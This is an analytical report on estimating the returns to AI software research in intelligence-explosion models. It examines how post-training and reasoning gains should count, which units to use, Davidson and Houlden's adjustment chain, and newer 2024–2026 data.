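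The gains also extend beyond questions with checkable answers. On AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and was probably trained with more compute. Still, most tests pose short, well-defined problems. A tenfold gain on science and mathematics questions is reasonably good evidence of a large improvement in those subjects, but much weaker evidence of improvement in the long, poorly specified work that makes up most research.

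### From a single gain to a yearly rate

A single comparison doesn't give the growth rate needed to estimate r. The version of GPT-4o that Ho and Berg used came out in November 2024, and OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December. Treating that one-month gap as the time a ninefold gain took would imply growth of about 280 billion-fold a year. Spreading a tenfold gain over one year gives 2.3 log points per year, while spreading it over five years gives 0.46. If reasoning training were a single discovery with no later improvements, it would raise software quality once and add nothing to growth afterwards.

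Estimating a growth rate requires measuring the gain on at least two dates against the same pretraining baseline. If post-training was worth a factor of 10 at one date and a factor of 30 a year later, the growth rate is ln(30/10), or about 1.1 log points per year. Developers may have achieved part of such an increase by using more compute for reinforcement learning.

Davidson and colleagues recommended tracking the gain in this way. They thought fine-tuning data and agent programs had more room to improve than taking the most common answer, which might be a "one time gain" because there may not be a much better way to choose among answers.

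Lifland and colleagues roughly estimated the rate of post-training gains from methods published between May 2020 and October 2023. They guessed each method's gain on an average task, sorted the methods into five groups and kept a running total for each group. By the end of the period, the totals were 169 for better fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. To combine them, they counted the largest total in full and raised each of the others to a progressively smaller power, which gives a gain of about 45,000. Multiplying the totals without this adjustment would give about 860 million.

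The resulting trend was a tenfold gain per year, or 2.3 log points. Other defensible assumptions about how well the methods combine gave a range from 4-fold to 40-fold. Developers were also spending more compute on these methods, so the gain at a fixed cost would have grown more slowly, but Lifland and colleagues expected methods missing from the estimate to roughly offset this. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously and called for experiments that test combinations of methods on a fixed model. They also came to see the compute-equivalent gain as a seriously flawed measure over long periods, and tentatively recommended forecasting test scores directly.

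Their data end before reasoning training. A later estimate by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, but does not separate its effect from that of pretraining. Scher measured the annual decline in the training compute needed to reach a given score on a combined index. The median decline was 16-fold and his weighted average was about 60-fold, but individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. These figures measure how fast developers catch up with an existing capability, which they can do partly by training on the outputs of stronger models.

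One of Scher's checks comes closer to isolating the effect of post-training. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and took about a tenth as much compute to train. Scher found that the two models were very close in capability before post-training, but that afterwards the newer one was well ahead when it used step-by-step reasoning. Post-training had evidently added more to the newer model. That model also cost more to run, because it wrote many more tokens at a similar price per token.

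As of September 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work in *AI software progress* included no newer version of Ho and Berg's calculation. The best evidence from 2026 on whether reasoning brought a jump or faster growth uses test scores directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, the most accurate fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. This suggests that the first comparison between o1 and GPT-4o captured only the beginning of the gain.

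The three measures were a general index of capabilities, an index of mathematics scores, and the length of software tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions recent training has focused on. But the data cover only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so a change in speed would have been hard to detect.

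Reasoning training also arrived together with other changes, including more compute for running models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the general index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The index uses each model's best result across thinking-effort settings, so it can't separate the effect of better training from that of longer thinking.

On that index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. To convert those points into a growth rate for software quality, researchers need to know how many points a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds. They then subtract the growth in training compute over the same period.

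## Should these gains count, and in what unit?

Gains from post-training and reasoning belong in an estimate of r, because companies do AI research with models that have both. But a compute-equivalent gain can't go directly into the estimate. It measures how much pretraining an improvement replaces, while the feedback loop depends on how much research a fixed stock of chips can produce. The same tenfold gain can raise or lower that output, depending on how many extra tokens the model uses and how much better its work is.

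### Why the gains belong in r

A base model could do little research by itself. The systems that now work inside AI companies depend on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and scaffolding as well as pretraining. At Anthropic, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, such systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that the systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Better pretraining contributed to these increases too, but no company uses a model for research without post-training it first.

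Another reason to include these gains is that they may depend less on new hardware and long training runs. A pretraining run can take three months or more, which could slow an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training. Eth and Davidson add that experiments on fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding generally don't need much compute, so they could continue even if hardware stopped growing. Reasoning training may be an exception, since its results improve as developers use more compute.

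Adding the gains to a figure for pretraining is harder, because the two growth rates can be added only if post-training is worth the same factor on any base model. Suppose a fixed post-training method is worth a factor of 3 on last year's base model and a factor of 10 on this year's. The measured gain has grown by 1.2 log points in a year, although nobody has improved post-training. That increase is still software progress if the new base model is better because of better algorithms, but if it is better because it used more compute, the increase would stop when hardware stopped growing. Forethought also raises the possibility that post-training has strongly diminishing returns when the base model stays the same.

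The gains also vary across tasks, and are largest on problems like those used in reasoning training. Some AI research tasks resemble these problems, such as making a program run faster, while others are very different, such as choosing a research direction. If progress is limited by the tasks where reasoning helps least, an average over benchmark questions is a poor guide to the gain in research.

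### Three candidate units

Most published estimates measure software quality by training efficiency. A compute-equivalent gain fits this unit easily because both are measured in training compute, but neither includes the compute needed to run a model.

Inference efficiency captures post-training and reasoning gains, and it is also the most direct guide to the size of an automated workforce. But it compares the cost of doing a fixed task at a fixed level of performance, so it can't measure a gain when no earlier model could do the task.

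The third candidate, equivalent parallel researchers, covers both kinds of improvement. Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled when an improvement raises AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. Forethought expresses the same idea in terms of copies, counting software as having doubled if a better model speeds up AI progress as much as running twice as many copies of the old one would. A threshold of 1 makes most sense in this unit because the E in the equation is effective research labour. But someone has to judge how many copies a gain in ability is worth.

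There is little evidence for that judgement. In a note for METR (2026), two of its researchers say that the most uncertain relationship in their model of AI research is how better capabilities affect the rate of algorithmic progress. The model, which they developed with seven other economists in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), has separate parameters for the effect of training compute on capabilities and for the effects of experiment compute and inference compute on algorithmic progress.

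Estimates can easily mix units. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts with AI research effort growing 25-fold a year and notes that a threefold annual gain from post-training would raise this to 75-fold. The threefold gain is in effective training compute, while research effort is measured in equivalent human researchers. Multiplying them assumes that a model with three times the effective training compute does three times as much research for the same running cost. It also assumes that companies use additional inference compute to run more instances, rather than to let each instance think for longer, as reasoning models do.

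### A tenfold gain in each unit

Suppose a reasoning model has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 and uses 15 times as many tokens per task as its predecessor, and that a token costs the same to generate in both models. Fifteen times as many tokens is about the middle of the range Ho and Berg found for extended thinking.

Software has improved tenfold in training efficiency. The effect on inference efficiency depends on the task. If the older model already did a task well enough, the extra reasoning only makes the task 15 times as expensive, and a sensible developer would turn the reasoning off.

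If the task requires the higher level of performance, the alternative to the reasoning model is a model that reaches the same level with ten times as much pretraining compute. Developers commonly divide extra compute about equally between a larger model and more data, so the alternative would be about √10, or 3.2, times as large and cost about 3.2 times as much to run per token. The reasoning model costs 15 times as much per task, which is 4.7 times as much as the larger model would cost.

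Reasoning also reduces the number of AI researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million, but if each used 15 times as many tokens, it could run 1.3 million. Total research output would then rise only if each did more than 15 times as much research as one of the original 20 million.

Whether total output rises depends on how training efficiency converts into effective labour. If the two rise in proportion, as Chan and colleagues assume, each copy is worth 10 old ones and total output falls by a third. Forethought estimates that each doubling of effective training compute is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. Each copy would then be worth 100 old ones, and total output would rise 6.7-fold. Output would stay the same if each doubling of training compute were worth about 1.2 doublings of copies.

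The table shows the change in software quality as a multiple of its earlier level. The last column gives the results if developers later cut the extra tokens from 15 times to 3 times without reducing performance.

| Unit | 15 times the tokens | 3 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | 10 | 10 |
| Inference efficiency at the higher level of performance | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| Equivalent researchers, with output per copy proportional to training compute | 0.67 | 3.3 |
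| Equivalent researchers, with two doublings of copies per doubling of training compute | 6.7 | 33 |

Eth and Davidson expect costs to fall in this way. In one case they consider, the first AI able to do all AI research must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million such systems would at first do only as much work as a few thousand experts, but their number would grow as researchers made them more efficient.

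The unit therefore affects both when a gain appears and how large it is. If we measure by training efficiency, the whole tenfold gain arrives with the first reasoning model, and reducing the compute its reasoning needs adds nothing. If we measure in equivalent researchers with the proportional conversion, software gets slightly worse at first and then improves fivefold when reasoning needs less compute. Two analysts using different units could find very different growth rates for the same models over the same year.

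Some techniques reduce the compute needed for reasoning only by using more compute in training, which isn't software progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes research by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson finding that a developer can typically cut inference compute about tenfold by using somewhat more than ten times as much training compute. With fixed hardware, the additional training compute would have to come from other uses, such as experiments.

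### When more copies are no substitute

Converting ability into copies works best when the older model can sometimes do the task and a computer can check the answers. Suppose the older model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and the reasoning model in 50%, but each reasoning attempt uses 15 times as much compute. The older model needs 100 attempts per solution on average and the reasoning model needs two, so reasoning cuts the compute per solution from 100 units to 30. If the older model instead succeeds in 10% of its attempts, it needs only 10 units per solution, and reasoning triples the compute.

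If the older model never succeeds at a task, no number of copies can replace the reasoning model, and the gain measured in equivalent researchers is infinite. Extra copies also help little if nobody can tell which of their answers is right.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, built a model to address this problem. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

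### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the output AI produces on them per unit of inference compute. Both rise with a general level of AI technology, which improves by the same kind of equation as before.

The tasks are complements, so neglecting some of them holds back the whole. Tadepalli proves that research output can't exceed either of two limits:

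research output ≤ L + X

research output ≤ L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, and X is the labour AI systems supply, measured in human researchers. X equals a fixed amount of compute multiplied by efficiency. α (alpha) is capability, and σ (sigma) describes how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. A σ of zero means that it can't.

Nobody has estimated σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation, which makes the exponent about −2.6. With that value, if AI can do half of the tasks, research output can't exceed about six times what the humans would produce alone, however much compute is available. The limit rises to about 370 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks.

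Better efficiency raises X, and so the limit L + X. But if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually hold back overall progress, which economists call the Baumol effect. Better capability raises the limit that depends on α. If only capability improves, though, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the supply of automated labour doesn't grow.

Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns parameter:

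efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = g_α / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research input, and g_α is the rate at which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. Efficiency returns are the usual r applied to inference efficiency. Capability returns are the same measure applied to the limit that depends on α.

The smaller of the two determines the pace of progress in the long run, so progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. Unlike the usual condition, this one doesn't require full automation. In the model, the share of tasks done by humans can shrink towards zero but never reaches it.

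### What the data give

Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth. Half the weight goes to the decline in the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of science questions, and the rest is split equally among three estimates of training efficiency. The pooled estimate is 0.92 log points per year. Research input, based on staff numbers at AI companies, grows by 0.86 log points per year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

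Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 per year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to training compute.

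The next step is to convert longer horizons into a larger share of research. Tadepalli fits a curve to the times that people took to complete METR's tasks, which shows how working hours are spread over short and long tasks. According to this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for humans. The curve has a steepness of 1.31, and capability returns are

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

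or 3.45 with unrounded inputs.

The steepness is a weak point because it comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Using every task longer than an hour gives a steepness of 0.52, which would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, while much AI research has neither.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges that span the published evidence to represent the uncertainty. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, only capability returns were in 37%, only efficiency returns were in 7%, and neither was in 7%.

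Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise figure. A firmer finding is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

### Where reasoning gains land

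In this scheme, reasoning improves capability when it lets AI do research tasks it couldn't do before. Better work on a task AI could already do counts as efficiency, though most people would call it a capability improvement. Within a single task, Tadepalli treats doing outstanding work as equivalent to doing adequate work at low cost. Long reasoning therefore raises efficiency only if it multiplies the value of the work by more than it multiplies the cost, which is 15 times in the worked example. Making reasoning cheaper without losing quality always raises efficiency.

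Reasoning training could thus produce large gains without changing the conclusion. In a model with a single r, adding 1.1 log points a year from post-training to 1.1 from pretraining doubles the estimate of r. In Tadepalli's model, the lower of the two returns stays at 1.07 if the whole addition goes to capability. The addition would matter more if capability returns were near the bottom of their interval, because they would then be the lower of the two and would limit progress.

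The distinction doesn't fully solve the problem of Radford and the students. Tadepalli acknowledges that quality and quantity remain interchangeable within each task, which is more plausible for debugging a program than for choosing a research direction. An AI with better judgement than any human researcher would count only as more efficient at a task it could already do. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about what to research. It also can't describe what would happen once AI had automated research completely.

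A larger omission is compute for experiments. The model includes only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, so a shortage of chips for testing ideas can't slow progress in it. Including experiment compute also changes the measured returns. If research input includes it, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, that input grows by about 1.15 log points per year instead of 0.86, and efficiency returns fall to 0.80.

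The growth rates also come from different periods. The data on staff growth are mostly from late 2022 onwards, the data on inference efficiency run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the three estimates of training efficiency begin in 2012. The central value for efficiency returns is 1.07, so even a modest error from this mismatch could move it below 1.

### Counting each gain once

Whatever the unit, an analyst who adds post-training gains to an existing growth rate has to check that the rate doesn't already include them. Rates based on perplexity include almost none of these gains, but rates based on the test scores of finished models include at least some. For example, multiplying Aaron Scher's median estimate of 16-fold a year by a further threefold gain from post-training would count the same improvements twice.

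METR's time horizons also come from finished models, so Tadepalli's capability returns already include gains from reasoning. The pooled figure for efficiency combines one estimate from inference costs, which reflects finished models, with three from training efficiency, which leave out post-training.

Double counting is easier to miss when an estimate includes only part of the gain from post-training. Eth and Davidson compare two growth rates for language models. Training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, excluding gains from post-training. The amount of text a model could process per dollar doubled every 3.6 months, which reflects some post-training as well as cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on a compromise doubling time of about 6 months for efficiency in both training and running models. Adding the full gain from post-training to this estimate counts part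 of that gain twice.

### Matching the research to the results

An estimate can also go wrong by counting the gains from post-training in output while leaving the people who produced them out of research input. For example, a company might have 90 researchers on pretraining and 10 on post-training, then 180 and 120 a year later. Each group's work improves software by 1.1 log points during that year.

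For pretraining alone, research input doubled, a growth rate of 0.69, so r is about 1.6. Adding the gains from post-training without counting its researchers gives 2.2 / 0.69, or about 3.2. But the company's total research staff tripled, a growth rate of 1.1, so the correct r for all its research is 2.2 / 1.1, or 2.0. In this example, including post-training raises r by a quarter, whereas leaving out its researchers would make r appear to double.

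Chan and colleagues' general rule is that leaving a group of researchers out of the input makes the estimate of r wrong unless that group grows at the same rate as the researchers who are counted. The post-training workforce has probably grown faster than the rest, so leaving it out would make r too high.

Multiplying a finished estimate of r by a factor for post-training has the same effect, because it increases output and leaves input unchanged. This is legitimate when the input already includes post-training research, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI. But if the input is a count of people who publish on computer vision, the factor adds output from researchers who are not in that count.

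Research by AI systems creates a similar problem. Tadepalli uses the growth of human staff to measure the growth of research input, arguing that AI did only a small share of the work in the period studied. That is harder to defend for data from late 2026, because Anthropic reports that AI now completes about a quarter of its research and development with little supervision. If AI labour is growing faster than staff, an estimate based only on staff will overstate r.

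## How much does the post-training adjustment change the best-known estimate?

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 estimate for Forethought most clearly treats post-training as a separate step. Their median r is 1.2, just above the threshold. This includes a guessed factor of 1.45 for post-training, and without it the median falls to about 0.83.

### The chain of adjustments

Davidson and Houlden start from an r of 1.4 for computer vision, based on what they consider the best data available, and make five adjustments. They do not adjust for signs that r is somewhat higher in language models, because they consider that adjustment speculative and probably small.

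The first adjustment converts gains in training efficiency into an equivalent increase in the number of AI copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that each doubling of efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. In both figures, half a doubling comes from lower running costs and the rest from better capabilities. Davidson and Houlden give the experiments more weight and choose 2 doublings, which raises r to 2.8.

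Next they multiply by 1.45 for post-training, which brings r to about 4.

The other three adjustments lower r. In the past, growing compute let researchers run more experiments of any given size each year. That growth stops in a software intelligence explosion, so Davidson and Houlden reduce r from 4 to 3. They don't reduce it further because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and the number of those that developers can run hasn't risen. They also think post-training research depends much less on experiments.

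Growing hardware also let researchers find algorithms that work only at new scales. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress in image classification. The computer vision study behind the 1.4 figure found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives about 1.7.

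Finally, they expect returns to worsen as software improves. They assume that about 10 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement remain and that r falls linearly to zero over that range. At one order of magnitude every two years, software improves by about three orders of magnitude by 2030, which reduces r by 30%, to 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden use a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of their median of 1.2. About 58% of it lies above 1, which is consistent with their estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress will accelerate after full automation.

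### The reasons for 1.45

Davidson and Houlden support the post-training factor with a short argument but no data. They argue that fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting improve capabilities, as with o1, and can also let a model think faster, which "could be a big factor". They weigh this against the possibility of strongly diminishing returns on a fixed base model.

Davidson had posted an earlier version of the chain in an online discussion. There he said the size of the increase was hard to judge, guessed that it was between 1 and 2 times, and used 1.45, near the middle of that range.

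An appendix to the paper makes a similar adjustment to the speed of progress, shortening the doubling time of training efficiency from 8 or 9 months to 6 to allow for post-training. This speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. But it restates the same judgement, because the 6 months isn't calculated from data either.

A factor of 1.45 implies that post-training improves models fairly slowly. If training efficiency doubles every 9 months, it grows by 0.92 log points a year. Post-training would add 45% of that, which is 0.42 log points, or about 1.5-fold a year. Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year would require a factor of about 2.2, and Lifland and colleagues' rough trend of tenfold a year would require about 3.5. Neither figure is reliable, but both suggest that 1.45 is too low. One reason to use a lower factor is that the input behind the original 1.4 leaves out post-training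 researchers.

### The chain without post-training

Davidson and Houlden didn't publish a version without the post-training factor. The table shows their calculation redone with no factor and with a factor of 2, the top of Davidson's earlier range. The last row uses the same threefold range on either side of each median.

| Step | Published chain | No post-training factor | Post-training factor of 2 |
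|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Converting training efficiency into copies (× 2) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Post-training | 4 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| No growth in experiment compute (× 0.75) | 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Fixed hardware scale (× 9/16) | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Returns that worsen by 2030 (× 0.7) | 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| Probability that r is above 1 | 58% | 41% | 73% |

Each of the last three adjustments reduces r by a fixed percentage, so the final median changes in proportion to the post-training factor. The 0.83 may be slightly too high, because if post-training research depends less on experiments than pretraining research does, an estimate for pretraining alone should fall by more than a quarter when experiment compute stops growing.

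The median is above 1 if the post-training factor is above about 1.2, and Davidson's range for that factor, 1 to 2, includes values above and below this threshold. Whether the central case is acceleration or slowdown therefore depends on a judgement rather than a measurement. Other judgements in the estimate matter about as much. For example, using 1.7 instead of 2 to convert training efficiency into copies would lower the published median to 1.0.

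The post-training adjustment also determines the result in another appendix, where Davidson and Houlden consider only efficiency improvements. They estimate r at about 1 before the adjustment and between 1 and 2 after it.

Whether r starts at 1.2 or 0.83 has a modest effect on the first few months. In Davidson and Houlden's model, full automation at first makes software progress 8 times as fast, which cuts the doubling time from 3 months to about 11 days. With their median values for the other inputs, software improves a thousandfold in about 3.4 months if r starts at 1.2, and in about 5 months if it starts at 0.83. Even if r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after about eight doublings, because the model lowers r as software approaches its limits.

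### Do the adjustments fit together?

In principle, the capability and post-training factors don't count the same gains twice, even though post-training is one way to make models more capable. The capability factor of 2 converts training efficiency into copies, while the post-training factor of 1.45 adds improvements that are missing from the data on training efficiency.

But the chain applies the full conversion to those added improvements too. This is reasonable for fine-tuning that doesn't change how much compute the model needs to run, but not for long reasoning. In the earlier example, the reasoning model needs 15 times as many tokens, which cuts the gain from 100 times as many copies to 6.7 times, or about 41% of the full gain on a logarithmic scale. If all post-training gains shrank by the same proportion, the factor of 1.45 would fall to about 1.19 and the final median to 0.98. Developers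 could recover the difference later by reducing the compute that reasoning needs.

The discount for fixed hardware has weaker support. It depends on the assumption that growing hardware explains the whole difference between two image classification studies, although the studies also used different methods. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that OpenAI's method doesn't hold hardware fixed, because the compute needed for a given performance falls over time. Progress on fixed hardware might be slightly faster.

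Neither study covers post-training, which could depend on scale either more or less than image classification does. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho writes that human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, and that developers had to scale up to find out whether these methods worked. But Ho also thinks that progress from better data may depend less on scale, and raises the possibility that better reinforcement learning tasks alone could produce an explosion. The chain ends at about 1.5 if the discount doesn't apply to post-training at all, and at 0.83 if post-training stops improving once hardware is fixed.

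The reduction in r from 4 to 3 for experiment compute is smaller than the paper's model would suggest. The model weights labour and experiment compute equally, so if compute had grown as fast as the research workforce, holding it fixed would halve r from 4 to 2, and the final median would be about 0.8. Reducing r only to 3 implies that useful experiment compute grew about a third as fast as the workforce. Davidson and Houlden's point about very large experiments supports a smaller reduction, but they don't derive the reduction to 3.

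The last adjustment has two inconsistencies, which roughly cancel. First, its pace of one order of magnitude every two years includes only pretraining. If post-training makes progress 1.45 times as fast, software improves by about 4.4 orders of magnitude by 2030, and r drops to 0.97. Second, the adjustment places the limits about 10 orders of magnitude beyond present software, but elsewhere the paper places them 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that fully automates research. If that AI arrives in 2030 and the limits are 11 orders of magnitude beyond it, correcting both inconsistencies brings r back to 1.2, or to 0.93 without post-training.

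### Greenblatt's higher estimate

In the discussion where Davidson posted the earlier chain, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made an estimate that started from language models. Greenblatt estimated that software efficiency rises 3- to 4-fold a year across all stages of development. Over the same period, hardware grew about 4-fold a year and labour by the equivalent of 1.6-fold. Greenblatt gave labour a weight of 0.6 and compute 0.4, based on guesses and a few poll answers about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their compute.

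Another participant corrected an error in Greenblatt's method. With software growing 3.5-fold a year and hardware fixed in future, the corrected calculation is

r = 0.6 × ln 3.5 / (0.6 × ln 1.6 + 0.4 × ln 4) ≈ 0.9

Greenblatt then accepted Davidson's argument that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of labour, which raises the result to 1.8.

Post-training matters less to this conclusion. Greenblatt previously used threefold annual growth and raised the figure partly because of reasoning models. Returning to threefold growth would lower r only to about 1.6.

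The main disagreement is over the downward adjustments. Davidson and Houlden's discounts for fixed hardware scale and worsening returns would reduce Greenblatt's 1.8 to about 0.7. Greenblatt thought some of the discounts were unnecessary for language models, but that returns might worsen more sharply near the limits than a straight line implies. Greenblatt also conceded that the language-model numbers were less certain, because the rate of software progress came from "just eyeballing" it, but thought their closer relevance might outweigh this. Greenblatt put the chance that an explosion from software alone is feasible at roughly 50%.

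### Criticism of the presentation

When Davidson posted Forethought's paper on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader objected that its formal presentation hid how little evidence there was for its inputs. The reader argued that people would mistake the equations and simulations for evidence about how large an explosion would be. The reader's main example was the paper's estimate of how far software is from its limits. The paper suggests that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and the reader asked why the figure couldn't be three million.

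This distance also affects r. The last step of the chain would give 0.84 if 6 orders of magnitude remained instead of 10, and about 1.4 if 16 remained.

Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code and that the paper was long because it tried to estimate the inputs carefully. Stating the model precisely also let other people change the assumptions and see how the results changed. Davidson agreed that the uncertainty about the limits was wider than the paper's range, and removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description as a study of how big an explosion would be. An earlier draft had more caveats, but reviewers thought them excessive.

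The reader's objection applies even more strongly to the post-training factor of 1.45. For the limits, Davidson interviewed several people and listed possible sources of improvement, whereas the argument for this factor is a few sentences long. But the factor is a separate step, so anyone with a better measurement of post-training progress can replace it.

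## What happens to the estimate when data from 2024 to 2026 go in?

Newer measurements of software progress raise Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI from about 0.96 to between 1.0 and 3.6, depending on which measurement replaces the old one. Most of these values fall below 1 if compute for experiments stops growing. By 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial part of the research, so an estimate that counts only human staff will be too high.

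### Newer growth rates for software

Ho and Whitfill divided software growth of 1.1 log points a year by research input growth of 1.15 (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85). The 1.1 comes from pretraining data that end in 2023. Replacing the 1.1 and keeping the 1.15 shows how much the newer measurements alone change the estimate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured training efficiency using the benchmark scores of finished models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls. The table also includes Anson Ho's best guess for all of training, from his article for Epoch AI, and Aaron Scher's estimates of how fast developers catch up with existing capabilities. The ranges reflect only uncertainty about software growth. The last column divides r by three, Ho and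 Whitfill's correction for when compute for experiments no longer grows.

| Source | What the growth rate includes | Yearly gain | r | Range of r | r with fixed experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Pretraining only | 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.5–1.6 | 0.32 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute needed to run a model at a fixed score | 3.2-fold | 1.0 | 0.4–1.7 | 0.34 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Pretraining and some post-training | 6-fold | 1.6 | 0–3.4 | 0.52 |
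| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Pretraining and some post-training | 9-fold | 1.9 | 1.0–3.2 | 0.64 |
| Anson Ho's guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.6–3.4 | 0.67 |
| Scher, median | Catching up with existing capabilities | 16-fold | 2.4 | 0.6–9.0 | 0.80 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up with existing capabilities | 60-fold | 3.6 | – | 1.2 |

The Rosetta Stone method puts models on a common scale even if they never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with the equation

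score = S(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply scores rise as models improve, and S is a sigmoid. To get from capability to efficiency, they related C to training compute F:

C = k · log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. The estimates of k come from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each generation with the same methods at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. That compute requirement halved every 4.6 months, close to the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use.

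The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of about 5-fold and 4-fold, which give r values of 1.4 and 1.2. Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain and an r of 2.6. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but kept it because they found no strong reason to drop it.

The scores come from finished models, so they reflect post-training, but little public data exists on how much compute post-training used. Any compute missing from F makes software look more efficient than it is. The method also ignores the cost of running a model, so a model that scores higher because it generates more reasoning before it answers counts as better software.

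*The Price of Progress* treats long reasoning very differently, multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest available price per token. Gundlach and colleagues found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best performance for their price. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can run them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, leaving a gain of about threefold a year. Tadepalli gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

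A gain from reasoning enters this measure only if it makes a given score cheaper to reach. Gains from distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, count in full, even though someone had to train the larger model first. The rate at which prices fall also varies with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, before any adjustment for hardware or competition, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

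The estimate of r from inference costs is about 1.0, close to Tadepalli's 1.07. It doesn't count new abilities, so it omits much of what reasoning training achieved.

### The tenfold guess and faster estimates

Anson Ho's figure of 10-fold a year is a judgement based on several weak estimates. He puts an 80% probability on a range of 2- to 50-fold and says the numbers might change from one day to the next. In one comparison he cites, gpt-oss-20b was trained with the same compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad knowledge test, which suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. That would give an r of 0.6 to 1.4.

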